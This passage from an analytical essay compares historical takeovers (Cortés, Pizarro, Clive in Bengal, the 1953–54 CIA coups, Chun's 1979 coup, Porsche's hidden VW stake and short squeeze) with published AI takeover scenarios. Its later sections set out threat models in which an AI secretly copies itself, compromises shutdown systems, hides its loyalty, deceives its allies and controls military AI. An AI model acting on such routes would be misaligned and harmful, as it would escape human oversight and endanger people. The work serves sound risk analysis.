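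The Agnelli family used a similar method to keep control of the Italian carmaker Fiat. Fiat's banks were about to convert a loan into shares, which would have reduced the family's stake from about 30 per cent to less than 25 per cent. In April 2005 a family company, Exor, secretly signed a swap with the bank Merrill Lynch on 90 million Fiat shares. In August other family companies publicly denied preparing any such move. In September Exor settled the swap in shares instead of cash, and the family kept its 30 per cent. The regulator fined those involved.

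Porsche's hidden stake therefore has an *earlier parallel* in both countries. There is no known evidence that Porsche's managers or Maple's bankers knew of either case. The Agnellis' swap cannot have inspired the Porsche families' resolution of July 2005, because it became public only in September. Perry's case was already public, and in 2006 the law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black described it and others in print as "hidden (morphable) ownership". But Porsche hardly needed an example, because a lawyer who read the disclosure rules closely could see that they did not mention cash-settled contracts. The idea, which in other cases came from precedent, may have come here from the text of the law, and language models are trained on large amounts of legal text.

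The scale was new, and so was adding a hidden position to a public stake. Perry's hidden position was in a small company, whereas Porsche's was more than 30 per cent of a company many times its own size.

### The short squeeze

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply before returning them. If the price rises instead, the possible loss has no upper limit. In October 2008 VW's voting shares looked like an obvious target for short sellers. Analysts valued them on average at €134, but they closed at €358 on 17 October.

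On Sunday 26 October 2008, Porsche SE announced that it held 42.6 per cent of VW's voting shares and options on another 31.5 per cent, 74.1 per cent in all (*Porsche heads for domination agreement*, 2008). It planned to reach 75 per cent in 2009 and then seek a domination agreement, a contract that would let it direct VW's management. The banks held shares to cover the options, and Lower Saxony was not selling, so few shares were left on the market.

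| Holder | Percentage of VW's voting shares |
|---|---|
| Porsche | 42.6 |
| Banks, to cover Porsche's options | 31.5 |
| Lower Saxony | 20.3 |
| Everyone else | 5.6 |

Short sellers had borrowed and sold about 13 per cent of VW's shares. Those shares had new owners who could sell them back, so outside investors owned 5.6 + 13 = 18.6 per cent in total, and the short sellers had to buy about 70 per cent of that. Comparing 13 per cent with 5.6 per cent is slightly misleading, because it leaves out the new owners and suggests that the short sellers needed more than twice as many shares as there were. Buying enough shares was possible in principle, but index funds had to hold theirs because VW was in Germany's main share index, and other owners had no reason to sell cheaply to people who were forced to buy.

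VW's share price rose from €211 on Friday to more than €1,005 on Tuesday, briefly making VW the world's most valuable listed company. Short sellers lost over €20 billion. On Wednesday, Porsche denied all responsibility and offered to settle options on up to 5 per cent of the shares, which would let the banks sell that many (Porsche SE, *Short Sellers Responsible for Extreme Price Movements in Volkswagen Ordinary Shares*, 2008). The price closed at €512 that day (*Porsche makes €6.83bn on VW options*). Allen and colleagues put Porsche's profit from the squeeze at at least €6 billion.

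Squeezes like this were fairly common on American stock markets before the 1930s, so the step has an *earlier parallel*. The closest is from 1901, when two groups of financiers were fighting for control of the Northern Pacific railway. Together they bought more shares than existed, because short sellers had sold the groups shares they did not own. Neither group had set out to trap the short sellers, and after the price reached $1,000, both let them settle for $150 a share.

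Whether Porsche did is disputed. VW's share price fell by 41 per cent in the week before the announcement. The value of Porsche's calls dropped from €20.5 billion to €8.5 billion, and what it owed on its puts rose from €77 million to €3.7 billion. Allen and colleagues argue that Porsche made the announcement to avoid insolvency. They calculate that a further fall could have brought its losses over two weeks to €22.8 billion, more than the €16.85 billion of equity in its last accounts.

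Porsche was in real danger because it had to find cash almost daily as security for its options. But the calculation assumes a price fall that has about a one-in-twenty chance in its own model. It also counts losses from a peak in mid-October. VW's shares cost about as much on 24 October as they had in mid-August, so much of the loss up to then only cancelled recent gains. The squeeze also hurt Porsche's plan. In November its chief executive, Wendelin Wiedeking, postponed buying a majority because the shares had become too expensive, as DW reported. A company desperate for cash might still have accepted that setback.

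### The debt crisis and Volkswagen's purchase of Porsche

By 5 January 2009 Porsche owned 50.76 per cent of VW, but it had borrowed €10 billion, its car sales were falling, and it was losing more on its options as VW's share price fell. A domination agreement would have given Porsche access to VW's cash. Buyers had used the target's own money to repay takeover debt since at least the leveraged buyouts of the 1980s, so this step was *standard practice*. However, Porsche could not carry it out without Lower Saxony's consent.

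Porsche had bought shares and borrowed as though Lower Saxony's veto would disappear. It had reason to expect this, because the European Court of Justice had ruled against the VW law in October 2007. In March 2008 Porsche asked for a shareholders' vote to remove the 80 per cent rule from VW's articles, according to Porsche SE's *Judgment of European Court of Justice must be reflected in the VW* (2008). But the German government kept the veto when it revised the law, and the same court accepted the revision in 2013.

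Porsche only just managed to refinance the €10 billion loan in March 2009. In June a state-owned bank refused to lend it another €1.75 billion. Wiedeking and the finance director, Holger Härter, left in July. Qatar bought a tenth of the voting shares in Porsche SE and most of Porsche's options on VW shares. VW bought 49.9 per cent of Porsche's car business in December and the rest in 2012.

VW's purchase of its bidder had an earlier parallel in the "Pac-Man defence", in which a takeover target bids for the company trying to buy it. In 1982, for example, Martin Marietta answered a bid from Bendix by bidding for Bendix. VW, however, waited until Porsche had run short of money and then negotiated with Porsche's owners.

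Those owners still control Porsche SE, which held 53.3 per cent of VW's voting shares in June 2026, according to Porsche SE's *Half-yearly financial report* (2026). Porsche the carmaker became part of VW, the company it had tried to take over. Although the plan failed for Wiedeking, it largely succeeded for the families behind Porsche, who ended up with a majority of the votes in both companies.

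### The courts and the disclosure law

In March 2016 a Stuttgart court acquitted Wiedeking and Härter of market manipulation (Staudenmaier, 2016, *Court acquits ex-Porsche executives in VW case*). The prosecutors withdrew their appeal that July. The same court had fined Härter in 2013 for misleading a bank during the refinancing.

Investors have done little better. In 2014 a US appeals court held that American securities-fraud law did not cover the hedge funds' claims over swaps tied to VW's shares, so it did not have to decide whether Porsche had lied. Nineteen funds sued in Germany for €1.2 billion and lost because they could not prove that Porsche had acted "deliberately and contrary to honest practices", according to DW's *Porsche wins over hedge funds* (2015).

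In the largest remaining case, investors are claiming about €5.4 billion. According to the summary in BGH (2023), an order of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, they allege that Porsche first falsely denied wanting to take over VW, then falsely announced a takeover after the financial crisis had made one impossible. A court in Celle rejected their argument in 2022. According to Gulf Times' *Porsche wins dismissal of 53bn case linked to Volkswagen saga*, the judge thought that Porsche's phrase "more than 50%" had not ruled out a 75% stake. The investors' appeal was still pending in mid-2026.

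Allen and colleagues blame weak enforcement for the lack of convictions. They note that only 21 of the 647 market-manipulation investigations the German regulator opened between 2016 and 2018 ended in conviction after a full trial. These figures cannot show whether Porsche broke the law, and the courts that examined its conduct did not find that it had.

Parliament instead changed the rules, and since February 2012 investors in German companies have had to disclose cash-settled positions once those positions reach 5 per cent of the votes. Like the poison pill, the new rule made a successful method much harder to repeat.

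### Schaeffler and Continental

The matched attempt took place in the same country and year. In July 2008 Schaeffler, a family-owned maker of bearings, revealed that it had access to almost 36 per cent of Continental, a car-parts and tyre company about three times its size. Cash-settled derivatives accounted for about 28 per cent of Continental's shares. The regulator investigated and decided that Schaeffler had not had to disclose them. Merrill Lynch, the Agnellis' bank in 2005, arranged the derivatives, so Schaeffler may have learned the method from its bankers.

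Schaeffler nearly failed for a different reason. It offered all of Continental's shareholders a fixed price, eventually €75 a share, and then the financial crisis pushed the market price far below that. Many more shareholders accepted the offer than Schaeffler wanted, and it had to buy their shares. It took on more than €10 billion of debt and asked the government for help in 2009. But its banks kept lending, and the Schaeffler family kept control of Continental.

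Porsche and Schaeffler both hid a large position and borrowed too much just before a crash, so neither secrecy nor debt explains the different results. No state government could veto Schaeffler's bid. Schaeffler also reached an agreement with Continental's board in August 2008, promising to keep its stake below 50 per cent for four years. Porsche needed VW's cash to pay for the takeover, and could get it only if the law changed in time.

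## What the historical cases share and where they differ

Porsche and Schaeffler took similar steps at about the same time, but only Schaeffler kept control of its target. Each of the other cases has a counterpart with the opposite result. In this table, each step is labelled in brackets, and the last column gives the most likely reason for the difference.

| Case | Main steps | Route of transmission | What was improvised | Matched attempt |
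|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Use a town council to escape a superior (earlier parallel); ally with Tlaxcala (standard practice); capture the emperor (earlier parallel); rule through him (new) | Experience and talk in the Caribbean; Castilian law from writing | Destroying the ships; defeating Narváez; the siege | Montejo in Yucatán failed for years: no single ruler or capital to capture |
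| Peru, 1532–33 | Approach one side in a civil war (standard practice); read out a legal demand (copied); lure and ambush the emperor (standard practice); rule through him (earlier parallel) | Pizarro's own expeditions and talk; a written text for the demand | The ransom; the choice of client rulers | De Soto in North America failed: his captives' orders did not reach far |
| Bengal, 1756–65 | Win over the ruler's commander (standard practice at court); write a second treaty to deceive a go-between (new); pay troops from a client's land revenue (copied) | Clive's wars against French clients; the court's memory of 1740 | The attack at Plassey; the war with Mir Qasim | The march on Pune failed: no leading commander had agreed to change sides |
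| Iran and Guatemala, 1953–54 | Bribes, press campaigns and crowds (standard practice); gangs posing as communists (earlier parallel); a Guatemalan plan based on Iran (copied); false radio reports (earlier parallel) | Earlier secret work; Roosevelt's talk in Washington | The recovery after the failed arrest of Mossadeq | Cuba failed: Castro had replaced the old army |
| South Korea, 1979–80 | Arrest the army chief (earlier parallel); declare martial law, ban politics and close the assembly (standard practice) | Chun's own experience of 1961 and 1972 | Using a murder inquiry as grounds for the arrest | Yoon failed in 2024: he had not secured the army first |
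| Volkswagen, 2005–09 | Build a stake and deny wanting control (standard practice); hide a further stake in options (earlier parallel); squeeze short sellers (earlier parallel) | Possibly the text of the disclosure rules | Announcing the hidden stake in October 2008 | Schaeffler succeeded with Continental: no state could veto its bid |

The steps that did most to decide the outcomes, such as the alliance with Tlaxcala, the ambush at Cajamarca and the agreement with Mir Jafar, had precedents, at least when described in fairly general terms. The new steps mattered less. Clive could have paid Omichund instead of deceiving him, and Restall doubts that Cortés ever ruled through Moctezuma. This counts against the strong form of premise 3, that the written record contains no examples of the relevant kind of move.

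Five steps are labelled *copied*, including those in the matched attempts. Two of them, the invasion of Cuba and Yoon's proclamation, belong to failures, and a third, Pizarro's legal demand, did little to help him. Copying a known example therefore doesn't seem to have improved anyone's chances much. But the evidence is biased toward failures, because courts and inspectors go through the papers of people who lose.

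### Which steps recur

The most common step is borrowed legality, which means acting in the name of an authority that others already accept. Cortés used the king's name, the Company used the Mughal emperor's, the CIA had the Shah's decrees, and Chun spent a night getting the president to approve an arrest that Chun had already made. Guatemala is the main exception among the successes, since the CIA had nobody there who could lawfully dismiss Arbenz. Borrowed legality is also the step that people most often learned from written sources.

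Alliances with a rival's enemies were decisive in Mexico and Bengal, and important in Peru and Iran. Chun needed them less because his secret society already held the key posts. Deception during talks occurred at Cajamarca, in Clive's soothing letter to the Nawab, and in Seoul in 1979, where both sides agreed to withdraw but only one did. Porsche's denials kept VW's share price down while it was buying, though it deceived no one in negotiations.

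People seizing control capture the leader or the treasury less often than the famous stories suggest. Pizarro and Chun each captured a key leader. The plotters in Tehran tried to arrest Mossadeq, failed, and overthrew him anyway. Porsche never got hold of VW's cash.

Many other steps appear only once. Ships on a lake, a false rebel radio station and cash-settled options each solved a problem specific to one case. Knowing only the common steps would not have been enough to take Tenochtitlan, which was surrounded by a lake.

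### What a finer description changes

Some of these labels may depend on how the steps are worded. One way to check is to add a true detail to the description of the decisive step in each case and see whether the precedent still fits.

These steps still have precedents when we describe them more specifically. In Peru, the attackers killed the ruler's followers at the meeting itself, as Ovando's forces had done at Xaragua. In Bengal, the commanders held their troops back during the battle, as Nasir Jang's commanders had done in 1750. The man arrested in Seoul was the army's chief of staff, and Park's junta had also arrested a chief of staff in 1961.

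Mexico and Volkswagen fit the pattern less well, because no known precedent matches the scale of Tlaxcala's help or of Porsche's hidden stake. But someone who knew of smaller examples could probably have thought of the larger versions. Iran is harder to judge. If we specify that the Shah himself had chosen the new prime minister, the closest precedent for that step is his appointment of Qavam in 1952, which collapsed in five days and so offered little encouragement.

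The finding therefore still holds in some cases when one more detail is added to the descriptions, but not in others. It would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the result had settled the descriptions beforehand.

### New results from old parts

Something similar exists for inventions. Examiners at the US Patent Office use about 161,000 technology codes to describe what is new in each patent. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) used these codes to study American patents from 1790 to 2010. A patent with codes A and C may be a new combination even if both codes appeared separately in earlier patents.

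Until about 1870, the numbers of codes and patents grew together. After that, the number of codes grew much more slowly, but a steady share of new patents, about six in ten, still introduced a new combination. The rest reused an existing one. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) uses "origination" only for the rarer inventions that need a new technological area, and treats it as the highest degree of novelty.

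Hindsight affects these figures too. When examiners introduce a code, they apply it to older patents, so a part can count as old even if nobody had recognised it as a separate part until then. Historians do the same when they call a medieval ransom a precedent for Cajamarca.

In a newer study, *Innovation by Displacement*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) dispute that combining existing ideas is what produces breakthroughs. They analysed 41 million scientific papers, measuring how unusual a mixture of journals each paper cited and whether later research cited the paper in place of the work it had built on. The two measures were negatively correlated, so papers with unusual mixtures were less likely to displace earlier ideas. Their best example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which laid the foundation for the modern computer. Its seven references were all ones that any young logician would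 have cited.

But Turing's parts were familiar, so the example doesn't show that breakthroughs need new parts. An earlier version of the study, *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu 2025), accepts that all creative thinking involves some recombination. It also cites work on 2,384 nanotechnology patents, in which new topics came more often from searching within a field than from combining distant fields. Conquistadors and coup plotters likewise took most of their steps from their own trade.

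Together these studies make it plausible that new results usually come from old parts, but they are only an analogy for seizures of power. A patented invention doesn't have to work against an opponent who is trying to stop it, and the databases leave out ideas that never became a patent or a paper.

### What the successes hide

A list of famous conquests similarly leaves out the attempts that failed. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example of the same problem from economics. Scholars had noticed that governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico kept workers under tight control while their economies grew fast, and concluded that controlling labour helped growth. When Geddes added slower-growing countries, whose governments repressed labour just as often, the relationship disappeared.

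The same could be true of any step in the table. Kokotajlo denied that the conquistadors had a few successes and many failures, since the Aztecs and Incas had the two biggest empires in the Americas. But there were large failures elsewhere. *Hernando de Soto's Expedition to La Florida (1539-1542)* (Hancock, 2022) reports that Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, led 600 men to Florida in 1527, and only four came back. De Soto followed with what History News Network describes as the largest and best-equipped army yet raised for the New World.

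De Soto even repeated the step that had worked best in Mexico, which was to ally with local people against their rivals. In what is now Arkansas, the Casqui asked the Spaniards to help them attack the rival chiefdom of Pacaha. Together they took its main town, but they found none of the gold that the Casqui had promised, and Pacaha had no empire for De Soto to take over.

Bayes' theorem shows why a common step is a poor guide to success:

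P(success | step) / P(success) = P(step | success) / P(step)

Suppose every successful expedition looked for local allies, but so did 95 per cent of all expeditions. Looking for allies then raises the chance of success by a factor of only 1/0.95, for example from 20 to 21 per cent. The step may still be indispensable, but knowing about it gives a planner almost no advantage over others.

One-sided examples can sway people even when they know the examples are one-sided. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked people to bet on whether a graduate or a college dropout would found a billion-dollar company. One group first saw five successful founders who had graduated, and another saw five from the same companies who had dropped out. The second group was 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout, although both groups had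 acknowledged that the examples were one-sided. Lifchits and colleagues also warn that a person or company has so many features that a few successes will nearly always share one. The list of recurring steps above is open to that objection, because the cases were already known when it was drawn up.

Selection bias in the cases affects estimates of how often such plans work more than it affects the no-precedent claim. A single conquest made of familiar steps is enough to show that a new result doesn't require new steps. The failures show that familiar steps aren't sufficient, but we can't tell from the matched attempts exactly what was missing, because De Soto's expedition differed from Pizarro's in more than one respect.

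### Signs of foresight and improvisation

The people in these cases all had some kind of world model, so we can't tell from a list of familiar steps how much foresight it took to choose and order them.

Suppose a planner knows twelve moves and needs a chain of eight different ones. The number of possible chains is

12!/4! = 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 19,958,400

Most of these chains make no sense, since nobody can rule through a captive before capturing him. If logic fixed the order completely, 495 chains would remain, one for each choice of eight moves out of twelve. But moves also need targets. If each move could be aimed at either of two people, there would be 126,720 chains, so someone who knew all twelve moves would still be far from knowing the plan.

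A planner who chooses one move at a time has a much easier task. The planner compares twelve options for the first move, eleven for the second and so on, 68 in all. This works only if the result of each move gives a fair idea of whether the chain is on course. Clive could often tell, because he had letters from the Nawab's court and could stop at each stage.

The best evidence of foresight comes from documents that people wrote before they knew the outcome, such as Clive's list of possible replacements for Mir Jafar and the CIA's April 1953 study on a coup in Tehran. The evidence for Cortés is weaker. Elliott cites an exchange on board ship just before the landing, in which a companion quoted a ballad about an exile who wins justice by entering the king's service. The exchange fits a plan to seek the king's pardon, but the chronicler who reports it wrote decades later.

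The case against Cortés's foresight is based partly on his record outside Mexico. Cañizares-Esguerra reports Restall's view that Cortés was a follower in the conquest of Cuba and incompetent in Honduras and California, and that the captains of the various Spanish factions made the key decisions in Mexico. Inga Clendinnen, who kept Cortés at the centre of the story, also found no Machiavellian logic in his strategy.

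Chance mattered as well. Hassig (2001), in *Counterfactuals and revisionism in historical explanation*, names half a dozen moments when a small change could have ended the conquest. On 30 June 1521, during the siege, Aztec troops pretended to flee along a causeway and then turned on the Spaniards who followed. Four warriors were dragging Cortés away when a soldier named Cristóbal de Olea killed them and died himself, a rescue that no plan could have provided for.

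An actor who improvises probably has no long plan, but may still be relying on a world model. Roosevelt's recovery in Tehran was largely improvised, but it depended on a correct belief about whom the army would follow. The longest plan in the table is Porsche's. Its owners set their goal in 2005, and the plan failed because the law did not change as they expected. On the whole, the successful actors seem to have thought carefully about the next step or two.

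The clearest signs that people acted out of habit come from failures. Dulles and his colleagues expected something to turn up in Cuba, and Yoon's defence minister may have copied an obsolete ban without thinking. This fits the idea that foresight separates successes from failures, but hindsight could also explain the contrast, since losers usually look thoughtless afterwards.

### The odds of a whole chain

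Even a well-chosen chain of steps can fail. If eight steps each succeed 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all eight succeed with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. If the actor can retry each step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 4 per cent of the time, and the probability that all eight succeed rises to 0.96⁸, or about 72 per cent. An actor who can recover from mistakes, as Roosevelt did, therefore needs much less luck.

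However, the steps are unlikely to be independent. According to Hassig, most of the Spaniards' allies left after the ambush on the causeway. They returned after the Spaniards had held out for several days. If Cortés had died, the alliance and the siege would probably have collapsed together.

The success of different steps can also depend on a shared cause, such as the kind of state they are used against. Suppose each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time against favourable targets and 65 per cent of the time against unfavourable ones, and half of all targets are of each kind. The average success rate for each step is still 80 per cent.

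| Assumption | All eight succeed, one try each | All eight succeed, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, 80% each | 17% | 72% |
| Target chosen at random | 35% | 67% |
| Favourable target | 66% | 98% |
| Unfavourable target | 3% | 35% |
| Independent steps, but a retry works only 40% of the time | 17% | 36% |

A shared cause raises the chance of getting through all the steps on the first try, but it makes retries less useful, because after one failure the target is probably unfavourable. It also makes the choice of target matter more than skill at any single step. These percentages are invented, but the pattern matches the case of De Soto, who had practised his steps in Peru and then used them where they could not lead to an empire.

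The last row allows for opponents who learn from the first failure, as Castro did from the air raid before the Bay of Pigs landing.

### How opponents adapted

Opponents adapted in nearly every case, some within days and others over decades. A historian interviewed in Mexico News Daily's *Historian’s book strives to better understand Mexico’s Spanish invaders* thinks Moctezuma knew about Narváez's landing early and used the news to get Cortés out of the capital. If so, the plan backfired, because Cortés came back with Narváez's men.

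Client rulers were especially dangerous to the conquerors, perhaps because they had seen the conquerors' methods from the inside. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed in Peru, escaped and led a revolt that, in Kokotajlo's account, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. In Bengal, Mir Qasim trained his soldiers in European methods. Both lost, but only after the conquests had nearly failed.

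Later countermeasures did more lasting damage to the method. Castro's government got rid of the kind of officers who had deserted Arbenz. South Korea sent Chun to prison, and Germany tightened its disclosure rules. Potential victims learn from a successful seizure of power as well as imitators do, so a famous precedent may be less useful than an obscure one.

Warning was not always enough. It saved Mossadeq from arrest on 15 August 1953, but he fell four days later.

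## Which steps in published AI takeover scenarios have precedents

The labels for the historical cases also apply to imagined ones, except for *copied*, which requires papers left by a real plotter. The other labels depend on whether people seizing power have made the same kind of move before. The descriptions again leave out that the actor is a machine, since that detail would make every step new.

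### Four scenarios

In a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a company trains an AI called Sable, which secretly copies itself to other computers. It gets money, recruits human helpers and causes a plague. The survivors need AI to treat the disease, so they hand over more and more of the economy to it, and eventually everyone dies. The book presents this as one of many possible courses of events.

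*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. In the worse one, an American company finds evidence that its best AI has goals of its own, but keeps using it because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI's successor wins the government's trust, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart at the expense of both countries, and kills almost everyone once robots can do the work that people did.

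In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry instead about human plotters, such as the head of an AI company, a president or a group of officers. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. This AI might openly obey one person, secretly serve one person, or be available to only a few people.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort stories of human extinction by who, if anyone, intends to kill people. In one story, robotics companies with their own means of defence drift into civil war with governments. In another, nobody intends harm, but robots gain legal rights, come to outnumber human voters and cover farmland with solar panels because growing food for people is no longer profitable.

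| Step | Scenario | Closest historical case | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money by theft or fraud | Sable | Bolshevik bank robberies before 1917 | Standard practice |
| Recruit helpers who don't know the final goal | Sable | The conspirators at the court of Bengal | Standard practice |
| Hide one's loyalty until the time comes | All but Critch and Tsimerman | Mir Jafar; Chun's secret society | Standard practice |
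| Make a secret deal with a rival's trusted servant | *AI 2027* | Dupleix and Nasir Jang's commanders | Earlier parallel |
| Cause a crisis and offer the remedy | Sable; Davidson and colleagues | The false communist gangs in Tehran | Earlier parallel |
| Announce that the coup has already won | Davidson and colleagues | Coup broadcasts | Standard practice |
| Decide policy while others keep their titles | *AI 2027*; Critch and Tsimerman | Client rulers in Peru and Bengal | Earlier parallel |
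| Seize a state without human supporters | Davidson and colleagues | None | New |
| Act through many identical copies | All but Critch and Tsimerman | None | New |
| Think many times faster than opponents on the spot | All but Critch and Tsimerman | None | New |
| Leave no human group in power | All but Davidson and colleagues | None | New |

Most of the steps that involve dealing with people have precedents. This is weaker evidence of how a real AI would act than it seems, because people wrote these scenarios and wanted readers to find them plausible. A writer who needs a believable way for an AI to gain influence will naturally choose bribery or blackmail over a method nobody has heard of. The table therefore shows that someone can tell a takeover story largely in familiar steps, but not that a real AI would choose them.

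One step in a scenario from Davidson and colleagues has an unusually close precedent in the radio announcement from Singh's coordination theory. In the scenario, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone that a coup has broad support and is already over. Unlike a radio announcement, the advice is private, but officers who know that their colleagues consult the same adviser can guess what those colleagues are being told.

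### Seizing power without supporters

Everyone in the historical cases needed other people's help. Cortés needed Tlaxcala, Clive needed Mir Jafar, and Chun needed officers who would take his calls and side with him. Davidson and colleagues argue that this need protects societies from tyranny, because even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. Colonel Cho did so in Seoul when he told the troops behind him not to cross the bridge. If AI systems that obey one person can replace these people, the protection disappears.

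Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each of them, independently, has a 98 per cent chance (an invented figure) of going along with it and keeping quiet. The chance that all 50 do so is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 200 people it is less than 2 per cent. Fifty copies of one AI with the same instructions and information would probably all make the same choice, so the chance that none of them refuses could be close to 98 per cent. The plotter might also be able to test a copy in advance, whereas Clive had to cross the river without knowing what Mir Jafar would do. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably tell which AI systems would support it.

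Published AI takeover scenarios describe four ways to control enough military AI for a coup. A state could build systems that put one leader's orders above the law, or buy systems with a secret loyalty that its tests failed to find. A plotter could hack many systems at once, which would be easier if the systems shared flaws. Or a company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI could quickly and secretly build its own army, with no human workers to report it.

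Small forces have taken power before. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana. But those soldiers succeeded only while larger forces stayed out of the way. In Gabon, French troops restored the president within two days. (That coup took place in 1964, not 1963 as Davidson and colleagues write.) There are many precedents for a few soldiers seizing a capital, but none for a takeover in which nobody else had to cooperate or stand aside.

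Most of these scenarios would also still need people's cooperation, but at an earlier date. Hacking, secret loyalties and a faulty chain of command all require a state to have already handed much of its force to machines, which takes years of decisions by legislators, generals and purchasing officials. In one of the scenarios, a president demands loyal AI throughout the executive branch, officials resign in protest, and the courts let it go ahead. Those people cooperate without joining a plot, much as the bankers of Bengal helped the Company because they expected only a new nawab. Only the secret army avoids this dependence, and it requires a company that can mine, manufacture and fight without employees.

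Rulers have also long sought soldiers loyal only to them. Medieval sultans in Egypt bought enslaved boys from abroad and trained them as cavalry. These soldiers, the Mamluks, killed the sultan in 1250 and ruled the country for more than 250 years. Mir Jafar faced a similar problem after he became Nawab with the Company's troops and ended up paying for them. Davidson and colleagues mention a similar danger for a coup leader who uses AI, which might only pretend to share the leader's aims and later take power for itself.

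In these scenarios, the aftermath of a successful coup has no such precedent. Pizarro had to find an Inca whom the nobility would accept, and the East India Company needed Bengal's bankers and tax collectors. A ruler with a workforce of loyal machines could dismiss everyone who had helped, and strikes would achieve nothing. Much of the conquerors' trouble came from client rulers and disappointed allies, and this ruler would not need clients or allies.

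### Copies and speed

The number of copies depends on how much computation it takes to match a person. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company in 2030 to have about 10²³ calculations per second at its disposal. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI is as efficient as the brain, the number of copies that could run at once is between

10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁶ and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10¹⁰

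or from a million to ten billion. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computation the brain really does. The calculation also assumes that the copies think at human speed. If they thought a hundred times faster, the same computers could run only a hundredth as many.

None of the historical actors could copy themselves, so a single death could end a campaign. Cortés's would probably have collapsed if he had died on the causeway in 1521. An AI with copies elsewhere could lose any one of them and carry on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that before anyone found out an AI was scheming, it could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

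Unlike human conspirators, copies of an AI are likely to make the same mistakes, so a second attempt by another copy adds less than one by a different person. A test that exposes one copy's disloyalty exposes the others' too. Chun could search among South Korea's officers for the few willing to join his coup, but a plotter could not do this with AI systems if they reliably refused to take part.

Speed has only a partial precedent. Moving faster than a distant superior has an *earlier parallel* in Bengal, where the plot against Siraj-ud-Daula was over before London could hear of it. But the Nawab could think as fast as Clive. An AI that thought ten times as fast as a person and never slept would do about 30 eight-hour days of thinking in one day. At a hundred times human speed, it could have done more than ten full days of thinking in the two and a half hours between Yoon's broadcast and the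 assembly's vote. The soldiers would still have needed just as long to reach the building, so speed of thought helps most where the decisive moves are messages, payments or computer intrusions.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions keep making decisions at their usual pace. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had moved ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

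In May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another without any plan helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares, and prices recovered within half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats this crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control, because traders had spent years handing the market over to such programs. The crash is a good precedent for events moving too fast for people to control, but not for a seizure of power, since nobody gained control of anything.

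### An end with no human rulers

In every historical case, some group of people ended up in charge. The Sable story and the worse ending of *AI 2027* finish with no humans left. What is new about this ending can be described without breaking the rule against mentioning that the actor is a machine. The victors don't need the defeated as workers, taxpayers or subjects, and none of the people who helped them share in the victory.

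The first half of that description has a precedent in some settler colonies. British settlers in Tasmania wanted land for sheep and had little use for Aboriginal labour. War and disease reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand in 1803 to a few hundred by the early 1830s. The second half has no known precedent. Tlaxcala's nobles kept privileges under Spanish rule for generations, and even Mir Jafar regained his throne.

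People join a conspiracy because they expect a share of the gains. If potential helpers understood that nobody would get one, the usual bargains would fail, so the AI in these scenarios has to keep its aim secret from its allies. Conquerors have often hidden their aims too, though they had less to hide than an AI that plans to leave its allies nothing.

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended extinction, people lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They give robots rights because many believe robots are sentient, and they elect politicians who promise to follow an AI's advice. Each decision resembles earlier decisions to extend rights or delegate authority, and none looks like an attack. The historical cases all involve an attacker, so they provide little evidence for or against such a process.

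### Chile in 1973 and the East India Company

Chin looks for a historical precedent for each of six catastrophic AI risks. For a sudden AI takeover he chooses the military coup against Salvador Allende, Chile's elected president, on 11 September 1973. Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 per cent in 1970 to 44 per cent in March 1973, but the armed forces still turned against him, and the dictatorship lasted 17 years. Chin sees the coup as a case of an established system quickly losing control to a powerful group with other aims, in a way that was hard to prevent or reverse. He acknowledges that people carried out the whole coup, but thinks an AI might one day organise something similar by coordinating people remotely.

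The comparison supports the claim that popularity and legal authority give little protection against the people who hold the weapons. It is less convincing as an example of surprise. A tank regiment had attacked the presidential palace in June 1973, and in August the lower house of Congress accused the government of breaking the constitution. Allende made Augusto Pinochet head of the army less than three weeks before the coup, and Pinochet seems to have joined the plotters only in the last few days. Chile had plenty of warning of a coup, but Allende misjudged Pinochet. The coup also needed the navy, the air force, the army and the police, so it is not a precedent for a takeover without supporters.

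Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, compares AI companies with the East India Company, which governed millions of people before the British government stepped in. She calls today's equivalent the "AI Raj" and thinks it is colonising humanity's accumulated knowledge. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the argument, in which she compared the Company's gradual expansion with how rapidly DOGE, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, entered the American government.

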